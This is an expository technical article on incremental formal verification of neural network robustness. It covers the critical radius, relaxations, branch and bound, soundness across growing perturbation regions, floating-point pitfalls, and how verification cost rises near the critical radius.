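# Incremental verification of neural network robustness across growing perturbation sizes

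## Robustness, the critical radius and what a verifier does

Neural network verification proves statements about every input in a region, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. One such statement is that a network is robust, meaning that slight changes to an input, such as a small shift in the value of each pixel of an image, do not change the network's answer. Ordinary networks are not automatically robust. Perturbations too faint for a person to notice can change the answer of an accurate image classifier, and similar errors would be hazardous in a network that advises an aircraft. A verifier is a program that takes one region of changes and tries to prove that none of them alters the answer. Incremental verification runs a verifier repeatedly on the same network and input, enlarging the proven region step by step, to find how much change the network provably tolerates.

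### The margin, the ball and the critical radius

A classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as pixel values, and computes one score per class. The class with the highest score is its answer. Fix an input x₀ that the network classifies correctly, and call its class y. The margin at any other input x is then

m(x) = (score of y at x) − (highest score of any other class at x).

If the margin is positive, the network still predicts y; if it is negative, some other class scores higher. Definitions differ on ties. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), requires a strictly positive margin. It is simpler to count a tie as no change, so that a violation requires m(x) < 0. The choice affects only whether a range includes its end point.

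Robustness depends on the sign of the smallest margin anywhere in the region. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) append to the network a few layers that compute the margin as its single output. The verifier then only has to determine whether that output can be zero or negative.

The region is usually a ball around x₀. Under the max norm, the ball of radius ε contains every input whose coordinates each lie within ε of the matching coordinate of x₀. The coordinates can vary independently, so this ball is a square with side 2ε in two dimensions and a box in n dimensions. In two dimensions, the Euclidean norm gives a disc instead, and the sum of absolute changes gives a diamond. The network is locally robust at x₀ with perturbation radius ε if m(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the ball.

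A smaller ball lies inside a larger one, so robustness at one radius carries over to every smaller radius. There is therefore a single threshold, the critical radius ε*. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, define it as an infimum, the greatest lower bound of the radii at which things go wrong:

ε* = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some x within distance ε of x₀ violates the property }.

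The critical radius is also called the adversarial radius, the local robustness radius or the maximum perturbation bound. Researchers who search for attacks rather than proofs find upper bounds on it and call it the minimum adversarial distortion, meaning the smallest change that fools the network.

Many researchers instead fix ε in advance and ask for a yes or no. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, object that the user may have no basis for choosing ε, and that the answer doesn't show how much perturbation a particular input tolerates. It can also hide a difference between two networks with similar pass rates, if the inputs of one tolerate barely more than ε and the inputs of the other tolerate much more.

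In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a network from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, on five arbitrary inputs at radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Three inputs were robust at every radius tested, so their critical radii are at least 0.1. The other two have critical radii between 0.025 and 0.05. A single test at 0.025 would not have revealed this difference because all five inputs would have passed. Katz and colleagues expected such variation and concluded that users will have to set an acceptable threshold for each input.

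### Neurons with two states

Much of the work on verification concerns networks built from ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). When z ≥ 0 the neuron is active and outputs z unchanged; when z < 0 it is inactive and outputs 0. The neuron is linear in either state, but its state may differ from one point of the region to another, which complicates verification.

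Li and colleagues call a neuron stable on a region if it provably keeps one state there, and unstable otherwise. If every neuron is stable, the network is linear on the region, and finding the smallest margin means minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. This is a linear program, which solvers can solve in polynomial time. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of states, each with its own linear program. Checking them all is infeasible for even a modest k, and the methods below avoid doing so in different ways.

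A network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two classes is enough to see how they differ. Let the first class have the constant score 1 and the second class the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Take the origin as the reference input. The network answers with the first class there, and the margin is

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The sums entering the two neurons are a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. In the ball of radius ε, x₁ and x₂ each range over [−ε, ε], so a and b each range over [−2ε, 2ε]. Both neurons are therefore unstable at every positive radius.

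### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation tracks a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's value. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. It does the reverse for the lower limit. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0. The method works through the network layer by layer and takes about as much computation as running the network a few times.

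In the example each neuron outputs something between 0 and 2ε, so

m(x) ≥ 1 − 2ε − 2ε = 1 − 4ε.

This is non-negative up to ε = 1/4, so 1/4 is a certified radius, a radius at which a verifier has proven robustness. It is a lower bound on ε*, but a loose one here, because no single input makes both a and b equal to 2ε. The sum a reaches 2ε only at the corner (ε, ε), and b only at (ε, −ε). The error arises because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if each had its own copy of x₂. In deep networks such errors accumulate from layer to layer, and Li and colleagues report that the resulting bounds are trivial on large networks with ordinary training.

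### The triangle relaxation

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, keeps the connection between neurons by describing each one with linear constraints instead of two numbers. Suppose interval arithmetic has shown that z lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u. The graph of ReLU over that range is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex shape around it is the triangle with those three corners, and three inequalities on the neuron's output v describe it:

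v ≥ 0,  v ≥ z,  v ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

A verifier replaces every unstable neuron with these constraints, keeps the exact linear equation for every stable one, and minimises the margin by linear programming. The triangle includes every value the neuron can produce, plus some it cannot, so the minimum over this larger set is a lower bound on the true minimum.

With l = −2ε and u = 2ε, the third inequality becomes v ≤ z/2 + ε. Only this upper line matters in the example, since both neurons enter the margin with a minus sign. Their outputs together are at most

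(a/2 + ε) + (b/2 + ε) = x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε,

because a + b = 2x₁ and x₂ cancels. Hence m(x) ≥ 1 − 3ε, and the certified radius rises to 1/3. The cancellation is what interval arithmetic could not see.

The relaxation is still loose: at the input (ε, 0) it lets each neuron output 1.5ε, whereas the real neurons output ε. Li and colleagues report that the full linear program usually certifies radii 1.5 to 5 times smaller than exact methods do. The example is at the low end of this range, with a certified radius of 1/3 against a true radius of 1/2. They also report solving times of hours to days for a single input on a typical network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. Faster tools therefore replace the triangle's two lower sides with one line, which lets them carry linear bounds from layer to layer without calling a solver.

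### Branch and bound

The remaining slack comes from not knowing the neurons' states, and a verifier can remove it by cases. Branch and bound, in the form that Bunel and colleagues set out for neural networks, keeps a list of open cases, at first just the whole query. The verifier takes a case from the list and computes a lower bound on the margin there, for instance with the triangle relaxation. If the bound is high enough, it closes the case. If the bound is too low, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the case in two, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. Each half gains a linear constraint and loses a triangle, so the bounds in it can only tighten. A concrete input with a negative margin ends the search at once. If the list runs empty, the region is robust. (Splitting the input region into smaller boxes also works, and some verifiers do that instead.)

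Take the example at ε = 0.4. The triangle relaxation gives m ≥ −0.2, which settles nothing, so split on the first neuron.

- First neuron inactive: it outputs 0, and the second neuron outputs at most 2ε = 0.8. So m ≥ 0.2, and this case closes.
- First neuron active: it outputs exactly x₁ + x₂, but the triangle around the second neuron still allows (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε. At the corner (ε, ε) the two add up to 3ε, and the bound stays at −0.2. Split again.
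  - Both active: the margin is 1 − 2x₁, at least 0.2.
  - Only the first active: the margin is 1 − (x₁ + x₂), at least 0.2.

Every case is now verified, so the network is robust at ε = 0.4. The first split improved the bound on only one of its two halves, and the proof needed three final cases, while brute force needs four. The same steps for a general ε give m(x) ≥ 1 − 2ε. This bound is exact because the margin at (ε, 0) is 1 − ε − ε, so the critical radius is ε* = 1/2.

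| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Certifies up to | At ε = 0.3 | At ε = 0.4 | At ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1 − 4ε | 1/4 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Triangle relaxation | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 | robust | unknown | unknown |
| Splitting both neurons | 1 − 2ε (exact) | 1/2 | robust | robust | violated, e.g. at (0.6, 0) |

Some queries can be proved without splitting. Bunel and colleagues illustrate their method on a network nearly identical to this one, with output −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) and inputs between −2 and 2. The task is to prove that the output stays above −5. Interval bounds give a lower bound of only −8. The triangle relaxation gives −4, because the two sums cancel completely, and this is enough to complete the proof.

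In the worst case, though, branch and bound splits every unstable neuron in every combination. The method is usable because this seldom happens. Katz and colleagues, whose solver also splits neurons when it has to, worked with networks of 300 ReLU neurons and often had to split only about a tenth of them before the tightened bounds fixed all the others. Branch and bound is still the leading approach. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with fast linear bounds on graphics processors, won the field's annual competition that year.

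### Sound, complete, and the three answers

A query is one call to a verifier about one region. It can end in three ways:

- robust: the verifier has a proof that no input in the region violates the property.
- violated: the verifier has a counterexample, a concrete input in the region with a negative margin.
- unknown: it has neither, because its bounds were too loose or because it ran out of time or memory.

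Many papers phrase the query as a search for a violation, so they report "UNSAT" when the network is robust and "SAT" when a violation exists.

A sound verifier never answers "robust" when the region contains a counterexample. All three methods above are sound in exact arithmetic, since each computes a lower bound on the true minimum. Deployed networks round their numbers, and *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the ways a proof can fail to carry over. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, always answers either "robust" or "violated". Branch and bound over neuron states is complete because once a case has fixed every neuron's state, the network is linear there and the linear program is exact. Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation are not complete on their own, and at ε = 0.4 both fail to prove a true statement.

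A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide a query only if it has enough time. Every real query has a time limit, so complete verifiers can also return "unknown". In an incremental procedure, a robust answer raises the certified radius and a violated answer puts an upper bound on ε*, but an unknown answer does neither. Treating it as a violation would report the network as non-robust when the verifier had only run out of time.

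The competition's scoring reflects the same distinctions. Ladner and colleagues report that a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, gets nothing for a timeout or an unknown, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must prove it, because the organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the input through the network and looking at the output.

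In this check, earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. This effectively enlarged the region, so one tool could prove the original region robust while another "refuted" it with a point just outside, and both results would count as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie in the region exactly. If its output meets the violation condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample no longer overturns another tool's proof. This matters when closing in on a critical radius, because the margins that decide the answer are close to zero near ε*.

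### Deciding robustness is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a violation exists, meaning an input that satisfies given linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies other linear constraints. Solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

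*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. Katz and colleagues had argued that one can guess a violating input and check it by running the network. This is quick only if some violating input has a short enough description, and they gave no bound on its length. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of every neuron and solve the resulting linear program, which also gives the missing bound. They also fixed the other half of the proof, which encodes a logic puzzle as a network. The original encoding allowed real-valued solutions that matched no solution of the puzzle.

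Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed bound. So the difficulty comes from determining which neurons are active or inactive, and branch and bound spends its time searching over these states.

A verifier's two definite answers differ in how hard they are to justify. A counterexample is short and easy to check, so the problem of deciding whether one exists is in NP. Proving that every input in the region satisfies the property is the complementary problem, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes is coNP-complete, and such a proof may have to cover a very large number of cases.

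Approximating the radius is also hard. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier certifies. The triangle relaxation reaches two thirds of ε* in the two-neuron example, but no such ratio holds in general.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that, under a standard complexity assumption, hard instances do not depend on perfectly aligned weights. Even when small random noise is added to every weight, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on all the resulting networks, even if they have only one hidden layer. This result concerns the worst starting network and does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. In their survey, Li and colleagues put the practical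 limit of complete verifiers at about 10,000 neurons for ordinarily trained networks and about 100,000 for networks trained with verification in mind.

### The incremental procedure

No single query returns ε*. What a series of queries can deliver is a bracket, the interval between the largest radius proven robust and the smallest radius known to be violated. Elsaleh and colleagues state the task in these terms: given a precision δ, find a certified lower bound and an upper bound on ε* that differ by at most δ. The same loop also serves regions that are not balls, and in general form it has five lines:

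```
1. choose a region R, using what is proven and refuted so far
2. answer ← verify(R)
3. robust: add R to the proven part; violated: store the counterexample; unknown: change neither
4. if the stopping test holds, return the proven part and the counterexamples
5. otherwise go to 1
```

On the two-neuron network, a complete verifier given the radii 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 returns robust, robust and violated. The bracket is then [0.4, 0.6], and further queries inside it narrow it around 1/2. If line 2 uses interval bounds instead, all three results are unknown. The loop can then raise the lower end of the bracket to at most 1/4, and because interval bounds never produce a counterexample, the bracket never gets an upper end, however many queries the user runs.

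## Why the accumulated region is proven robust

A robust answer applies to one region, but line 3 of the loop adds that region to everything proven before. Showing that the whole accumulated region is robust therefore requires combining the separate answers. Balls around one input are nested, so a robust answer for the largest ball also covers all the smaller ones. For a range of brightness or another feature, the whole range is proven robust if the proven slices cover it without gaps.

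### Nesting

Because the balls are nested, a robust answer at one radius also holds at every smaller one. An input at distance d with a negative margin lies in every ball of radius d or more, so the network is not robust at any of those radii. The distance d can be smaller than the radius of the query that found the input. On the two-neuron network, a query at radius 0.6 might return the counterexample (0.55, 0), where the margin is 1 − 0.55 − 0.55 = −0.1, so the upper end of the bracket would be 0.55 instead of 0.6.

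The argument works for any network or norm, whenever a smaller perturbation setting gives a subset of the region for a larger one and the property has to hold at every input in the region. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) applied it to an Airbus prototype, an image classifier with about 8,000 ReLU neurons. They studied noise, which changes each pixel independently by up to ε; brightness, which shifts all pixels by the same amount, at most β; and contrast, which scales each pixel's difference from a fixed mean by a factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

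Elboher and colleagues tested noise and brightness together on a grid of five values of ε and six of β. If the network is robust at one pair of values, it is also robust at every pair in which neither value is larger, and a counterexample at one pair also applies to every pair in which neither value is smaller. The border between robust and violated pairs is therefore a staircase. Following it takes a number of queries proportional to the side of the grid, whereas checking every pair would take a number proportional to the area. The researchers ran 13,231 queries and deduced the remaining 59% of the results. To test contrast, they used binary search over nine values of γ, running 3,915 queries and deducing the remaining 62% of the results.

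### Covering

With balls, each new query usually includes the old ball again, because most verifiers take a box as input and the newly added part isn't a box. In the max norm, the region between radius 0.4 and radius 0.5 is a hollow frame. Covering it takes 2n boxes for an input with n dimensions, one for each face, or 1,568 for an image of 28 × 28 pixels. A feature such as brightness varies along a single line, so the added part is another interval.

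In *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) based a procedure called VeeP on this fact. Write f(x, t) for the input x with the feature changed by t, so that f(x, 0) = x. The feature neighbourhood of diameter D contains f(x₀, t) for every t from 0 to D. VeeP keeps a running total s, the diameter proven so far, and submits to the verifier a slice of diameter δ that starts at f(x₀, s). If the verifier proves the slice robust, VeeP adds δ to s.

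The proof is by induction on the steps. At the start, s = 0 and the proven part contains only x₀, which the network classifies correctly. Suppose the claim holds for every t from 0 to s. If the verifier proves the next slice, any t between 0 and s + δ lies either in the old part or in the new slice, and neither contains a violation. If the verifier returns any other result, s does not change, so the claim still holds. The accumulated region is therefore proven robust after every step, so a user can stop at any time and keep the result.

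The induction needs a sound verifier and slices without gaps. (A verifier that reuses conflict clauses from earlier runs needs a separate argument that its answers are still sound.) Gaps are easy to overlook. Each slice in VeeP starts from an input that already carries a change of s, so the slices join up only if

f(f(x, s), δ) = f(x, s + δ).

Brightness satisfies this because shifting all pixels by s and then by δ is the same as shifting them by s + δ. Contrast reduction does not when t means multiplying by 1 − t. Two slices of 0.2 give a factor of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but a total reduction of 0.4 should give 0.6, so images with factors between 0.6 and 0.64 are left unverified. Defining each slice from the original input, as the set of f(x₀, t) with t from s to s + δ, removes the problem.

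Gaps are more likely when two quantities vary independently. In an appendix example, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen start with a square of side 4 whose lower corner is (0.6, 0.6). After the verifier fails on it, they split it into two squares of side 2, with lower corners at (0.6, 0.6) and (2.6, 2.6). These touch only at a corner, and the point (1.6, 3.6) is in neither. Covering the original square takes four squares of that size. Their actual algorithm for several features avoids this mistake by working through the region row by row, tracking the corners of the proven shape and reporting a box that fits inside it.

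### What a bad step size costs

The induction doesn't depend on how the procedure chose δ. VeeP predicts δ from the results of earlier queries, and the prediction may be poor. If δ is too large, the query fails, its time is wasted and s doesn't change. If δ is too small, the query succeeds but increases s only slightly, so the procedure needs more queries. Neither error adds an unproven input to the accumulated region, which is why Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen can call VeeP sound without guaranteeing its predictions.

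VeeP also terminates even if its predictions are bad. It never submits a slice smaller than a fixed minimum δ_min, so at most D/δ_min slices can succeed. After each failure, it reduces the next diameter by at least a fixed amount, so repeated failures soon bring the diameter down to δ_min, where one more failure ends the procedure.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the neighbourhood is robust up to s, but only assume that it could not have been extended by δ_min. When a slice of diameter δ_min fails verification, they assume that it contains a counterexample, although the verifier may have returned only "unknown".

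### Unknown answers

An unknown answer at one radius implies nothing about other radii. If a procedure records it as a violation, nesting extends that mistake to every larger radius. On the two-neuron network, the triangle relaxation returns unknown at 0.4. A procedure that recorded this as a violation would also wrongly conclude that the network is not robust at 0.45.

Elboher and colleagues allowed 22,500 seconds per query and 80 hours per image. They excluded 48 of their 1,145 images from the results because the noise and brightness queries ran out of time, so the reported percentages describe the other 1,097. The percentages would differ for the full set if images that take longer to verify also tend to be less robust, which the experiment cannot show.

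A verifier that times out at one radius may still get a result at a larger one. Just below ε*, a complete verifier has to prove every case with very little margin, and it may run out of time. Well above ε*, where counterexamples are plentiful, it may find one in seconds. In principle, it could also prove robustness at a larger radius after timing out at a smaller one, because branch and bound chooses its splits heuristically and may happen on a better order for the larger region. That proof would also cover the smaller radius.

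### Bounds that improve when the region grows

An incomplete verifier that uses interval bounds returns "robust" up to some radius and "unknown" beyond it. This is because when the input ranges shrink, every range computed from them shrinks or stays the same. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves this property, called inclusion isotonicity, for ReLU networks. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) states it in terms of the radius and uses it to search for the exact radius at which interval bounds stop certifying.

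The full triangle relaxation, too, can only weaken as the radius grows, provided each neuron's range [l, u] at a smaller radius lies inside its range at a larger one. The triangle is the smallest convex shape containing the graph of ReLU on [l, u], so the triangle for a narrower range lies inside the triangle for a wider one. At a smaller radius, the linear program therefore minimises over a subset of the points allowed at a larger radius, and its minimum can't be lower than the minimum there.

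Faster tools use a single line, v ≥ αz, as the lower side, with a slope α between 0 and 1. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes how DeepPoly, a popular method, chooses the slope. DeepPoly sets α to 1 if u > −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines. A tiny change in the range can flip the slope and move the final bound a long way.

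A network with one input x is enough to show the effect. Let the margin be

m(x) = 1.5 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x),

and let the region be 0 ≤ x ≤ δ. The margin falls from 1.5 to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 0.5 afterwards, so the network is robust for every δ. The neuron ReLU(x) is always active here and outputs x. The other neuron has z = x − 1, which ranges over [−1, δ − 1], so its slope flips just above δ = 2.

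| δ | Range of z | Slope α | Lower bound on the margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | [−1, 0.4] | 0 | 0.1 | robust |
| 1.8 | [−1, 0.8] | 0 | −0.3 | unknown |
| 2.2 | [−1, 1.2] | 1 | 0.5 | robust |

A binary search between 0 and 4 first tries δ = 2, and the verifier returns "unknown". If the search treats 2 as an upper limit, it converges to 1.5. This result is correct but far too low, because the same verifier would have succeeded at 4. A procedure that tried 2.2 after failing at 1.8 would get a proof that also covers 1.8, because the smaller region lies inside the larger one.

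The effect also occurs in CROWN, another method that carries linear bounds through the network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) gives a case in which one of CROWN's lower bounds drops from 1 to nearly 0 as a single weight passes zero, again because the slope flips. An appendix to *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives an example in which CROWN computes a worse bound for a box than for a larger box around it. This counterexample shows that smaller input intervals don't give tighter relaxations for every way of choosing slopes, contrary to a claim in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023). The claim does hold in the limit, since the 2024 paper also proves that the width of CROWN's bounds shrinks to zero along with the width of the box.

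According to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), leading verifiers now treat α as a parameter to optimise. In the example above, an optimiser would find α = 1 at δ = 1.8 and prove the region robust. On larger networks, an optimiser that stops early can still produce irregular answers. A verifier may therefore fail to prove robustness at one radius and succeed at a larger one, even though robustness at the larger radius implies robustness at the smaller.

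### Tolerating a fraction of errors

Nesting fails when the property doesn't have to hold at every input. In *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) accept a ball if the proportion of misclassified inputs in it is below a chosen fraction. They call this fraction ε, written τ here to distinguish it from the radius. They allow some errors because balls without any tend to be small. On one small CIFAR-10 network, a conventional verifier usually certified radii below 2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. With τ = 0.001, 70% of the balls passed at a radius of 18.49.

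Suppose the input is a single number and the network errs exactly at distances between 1 and 2 from x₀. The errors fill half the ball at radius 2 and a quarter of it at radius 4. If the tolerated error fraction is τ = 0.3, the network passes up to a radius of about 1.43, fails from there to about 3.33, and passes again beyond that. A pass at radius 4 therefore does not imply a pass at radius 2, and a binary search that tests radius 2 first never finds the pass at 4.

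Huang and colleagues still use binary search. They assume that the number of adversarial examples rises with the radius, which they say is unproven but usually true. In fact, the number can never fall, because a larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one. But binary search requires that the *proportion* not fall, and the one-dimensional example shows that it can fall.

It also happens in trained networks. In a small enough ball around a misclassified input, the proportion of errors is near 100%. Huang and colleagues found that 4.18% of the inputs misclassified by the network RegNetX had an error proportion below 1% at radius 52.86. They concluded that binary search is invalid for such inputs and recommended fixing the radius in advance.

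Their answers are statistical as well. The procedure samples inputs from the ball, and their experiments set the chance of wrongly accepting a ball to 0.001. Over 100 queries, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance could reach 10%, so anyone who joins statistical answers by covering has to set a correspondingly stricter limit for each query.

### Rounding errors

The arguments so far assume exact arithmetic. Computers store most real numbers approximately and round after each operation, so a mathematically sound verifier can still report a radius that is slightly too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that an attacker can exploit this error.

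Jin and colleagues began with linear classifiers, which classify x by the sign of w·x + b. The critical radius in the Euclidean norm has an exact formula, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, but rounding affects the computed value. The attack moves x towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then searches many neighbouring floating-point inputs for one that changes the classification. On random classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the success rate levelled off at around 50% when they measured the perturbation's size in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and was around 5% when they used a rigorous upper bound on that size. With exact certificates, the rate would have been zero in both settings.

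For neural networks, Jin and colleagues increased a perturbation in steps of 0.00001 until the network's classification changed, then ran verifiers on a query at exactly that distance. A sound verifier never reports that the network is robust at that distance. β-CROWN, a component of the α,β-CROWN tool, reported robustness for 53 of 2,078 images on a network with a single hidden neuron. A verifier built on the commercial optimiser Gurobi did the same for 1,531 of 9,671 images on an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden neurons. These tests computed the distances in floating point too, so some of the counterexamples may lie just outside the certified ball.

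These queries are very close to a violation, and an incremental search makes similar ones as it approaches ε*. Unlike a single query, though, an incremental search can check its answers against stored counterexamples. Because the regions are nested, a robust answer at or beyond the distance of a stored counterexample is a contradiction, which the loop can detect by comparing the current radius with that distance. The check catches only false robust answers for regions that contain a known counterexample.

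Rounding can also open gaps between slices. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 gives a number slightly above the exact sum of the two stored values. If a slice starts at 0.1 with diameter 0.2 and the next one starts at the rounded sum, the verifier misses a gap about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ wide between them. Making the slices overlap slightly closes the gap.

Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius does not guarantee soundness, whatever its size, because the error depends on the data and on the number of operations. They constructed a linear classifier with extreme weights for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000, although the relative error was minute because the radius was above 10¹⁶. They also found counterexamples that remained after a margin of 0.1 was subtracted.

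Jin and colleagues propose conservative rounding as a remedy. The program replaces every number with an interval, rounds lower ends down and upper ends up at each operation, and reports the lower end of the radius's interval. If every operation in the certification can be rounded this way, the result is sound on a real machine. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero. They did not apply it to a neural network verifier, where the linear-programming code would need the same rounding.

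A proof-producing verifier outputs evidence that a much simpler program can check. In branch and bound, the evidence consists of the list of cases and, for each one, the multipliers that turn its linear constraints into a contradiction. For example, in the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4 with both neurons active, the margin is 1 − 2x₁, so a violation needs 1 − 2x₁ < 0. Multiplying the constraint x₁ ≤ 0.4 by 2 gives 2x₁ ≤ 0.8, hence 1 − 2x₁ ≥ 0.2, ruling out a violation. The checker needs only the multiplier 2 and can do the arithmetic in exact fractions, so a wrong proof would fail the check however badly the search rounded. Elboher and colleagues leave the proof-producing version of their verifier, Marabou, to future work, so their results for the Airbus classifier do not yet have this protection.

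The deployed network also rounds, so a proof in exact arithmetic may not carry over to it, as Szász and colleagues argued in 2025. George and colleagues, who cite this argument, present TorchLean, a framework that defines the network inside Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every proof. The same definition can use exact numbers or 32-bit floating-point numbers with explicit rounding rules, so a theorem states which arithmetic it covers. Outside tools may supply interval or linear-bound certificates, but TorchLean accepts one only after checking it against this definition. The proofs don't cover the fast code for graphics processors, so users who run the network on it have to trust that it computes what the definition specifies.

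## How the cost of a query depends on the radius

The time a complete verifier needs for a query depends on the radius, so for the same network and input it can answer one query in seconds and time out on another. Queries are fast at small radii, become much slower as the radius approaches ε*, and usually get faster again beyond it, where the verifier can stop once it finds a counterexample. An incremental procedure narrows its bracket with queries closer and closer to ε*, so the slowest queries tend to come last.

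### Why a larger ball takes more work

For a neuron in the first layer, let z₀ be its value before ReLU at x₀, and let W be the sum of the absolute values of its weights. If every input can move by up to ε, this value ranges over exactly [z₀ − εW, z₀ + εW]. The neuron is therefore stable while ε is below |z₀| / W and unstable above that, so the number of unstable neurons in this layer can rise with the radius but never fall. The same holds in deeper layers if the verifier computes the ranges with interval arithmetic, because those ranges never shrink as the radius grows.

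The triangle around an unstable neuron grows too. It is loosest at z = 0, where the real neuron outputs 0 but the relaxation allows anything up to

−ul / (u − l) = (ε²W² − z₀²) / (2εW).

This excess is zero at the neuron's threshold and grows as ε increases beyond it. Meanwhile, the smallest true margin falls, which leaves less room for error. On the two-neuron network, at ε = 0.1 the true minimum is 0.8 and the relaxed bound is 0.1 below it, while at ε = 0.4 the true minimum is 0.2 and the relaxed bound is 0.4 below it.

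Each case for which the verifier computes a bound counts as a node. For the two-neuron network, the verifier needs one node up to ε = 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1/2 it needs five: the whole query, two halves after the first split, and two more after the second. Above 1/2 it needs only one again, because the relaxed minimum lies at x₁ = ε, where the real margin, 1 − 2ε, is negative, so that point is a counterexample and no split is needed.

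Five nodes take little computation, but the number multiplies in larger networks. One example is a network made of ten copies of the two-neuron network, each with its own two inputs, where the second class's score is the average of their ten scores. The critical radius is still 1/2, and the triangle relaxation alone still verifies only up to radius 1/3. Splitting one pair of neurons produces three final cases, as before, and raises the bound in each by ε/10. Splitting j pairs therefore produces 3ʲ final cases, each with a bound of 1 − 3ε + jε/10. The verifier must split enough pairs for this bound to reach zero in every case.

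| Radius ε | Pairs to split | Final cases | Nodes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 1 | robust |
| 0.35 | 2 | 9 | 17 | robust |
| 0.40 | 5 | 243 | 485 | robust |
| 0.45 | 8 | 6,561 | 13,121 | robust |
| 0.49 | 10 | 59,049 | 118,097 | robust |
| 0.51 | 0 | 1 | 1 | violated |

Raising the radius from 0.35 to 0.49 multiplies the number of nodes by almost 7,000. VeeP, the slicing procedure of Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, models the time a query takes as growing exponentially with the query's diameter.

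### Beyond the critical radius

The sudden drop at 0.51 depends on the relaxation leading directly to a counterexample. Counterexamples are generally rare just above ε*. On the two-neuron network, they fill about 1% of the ball at radius 0.51, 9% at radius 0.6 and 31% at radius 1. With ten copies, all ten pairs have to be near their worst case at once. The probability that a random input at radius 0.51 is a counterexample is then below 1 in 10¹⁶, so finding one by random sampling is impractical. How fast the required computation falls beyond ε* therefore depends on how well the verifier searches for counterexamples.

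*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) changes only the order in which branch and bound visits its cases. Its tool, Oliva, gives an open case a higher score the more splits led to it and the further its bound lies below zero. Oliva visits the highest-scoring cases first, because a case whose bound is still below zero after many splits, when little relaxation error is left, is more likely to contain a real counterexample.

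The greedy version of Oliva solved 539 of 690 queries within 1,000 seconds each. Ordinary branch and bound, which takes cases in the order they arrive, solved 276 with the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons. The median speed-up was 2.2 times, and the largest was 81 times. Zhang and colleagues found that Oliva helped most on violated queries, which makes sense because a proof of robustness has to close every case, whatever the order. Better ordering therefore saves time mainly at radii above ε*.

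### Measurements

The five networks in the same experiments had between 512 and 6,756 ReLU neurons and classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or CIFAR-10 images. More than half of the search trees built by ordinary branch and bound had between 50 and 1,000 nodes. Branch and bound solved only 40% of the queries in time, so many of these trees were unfinished, and a full proof would have needed more nodes.

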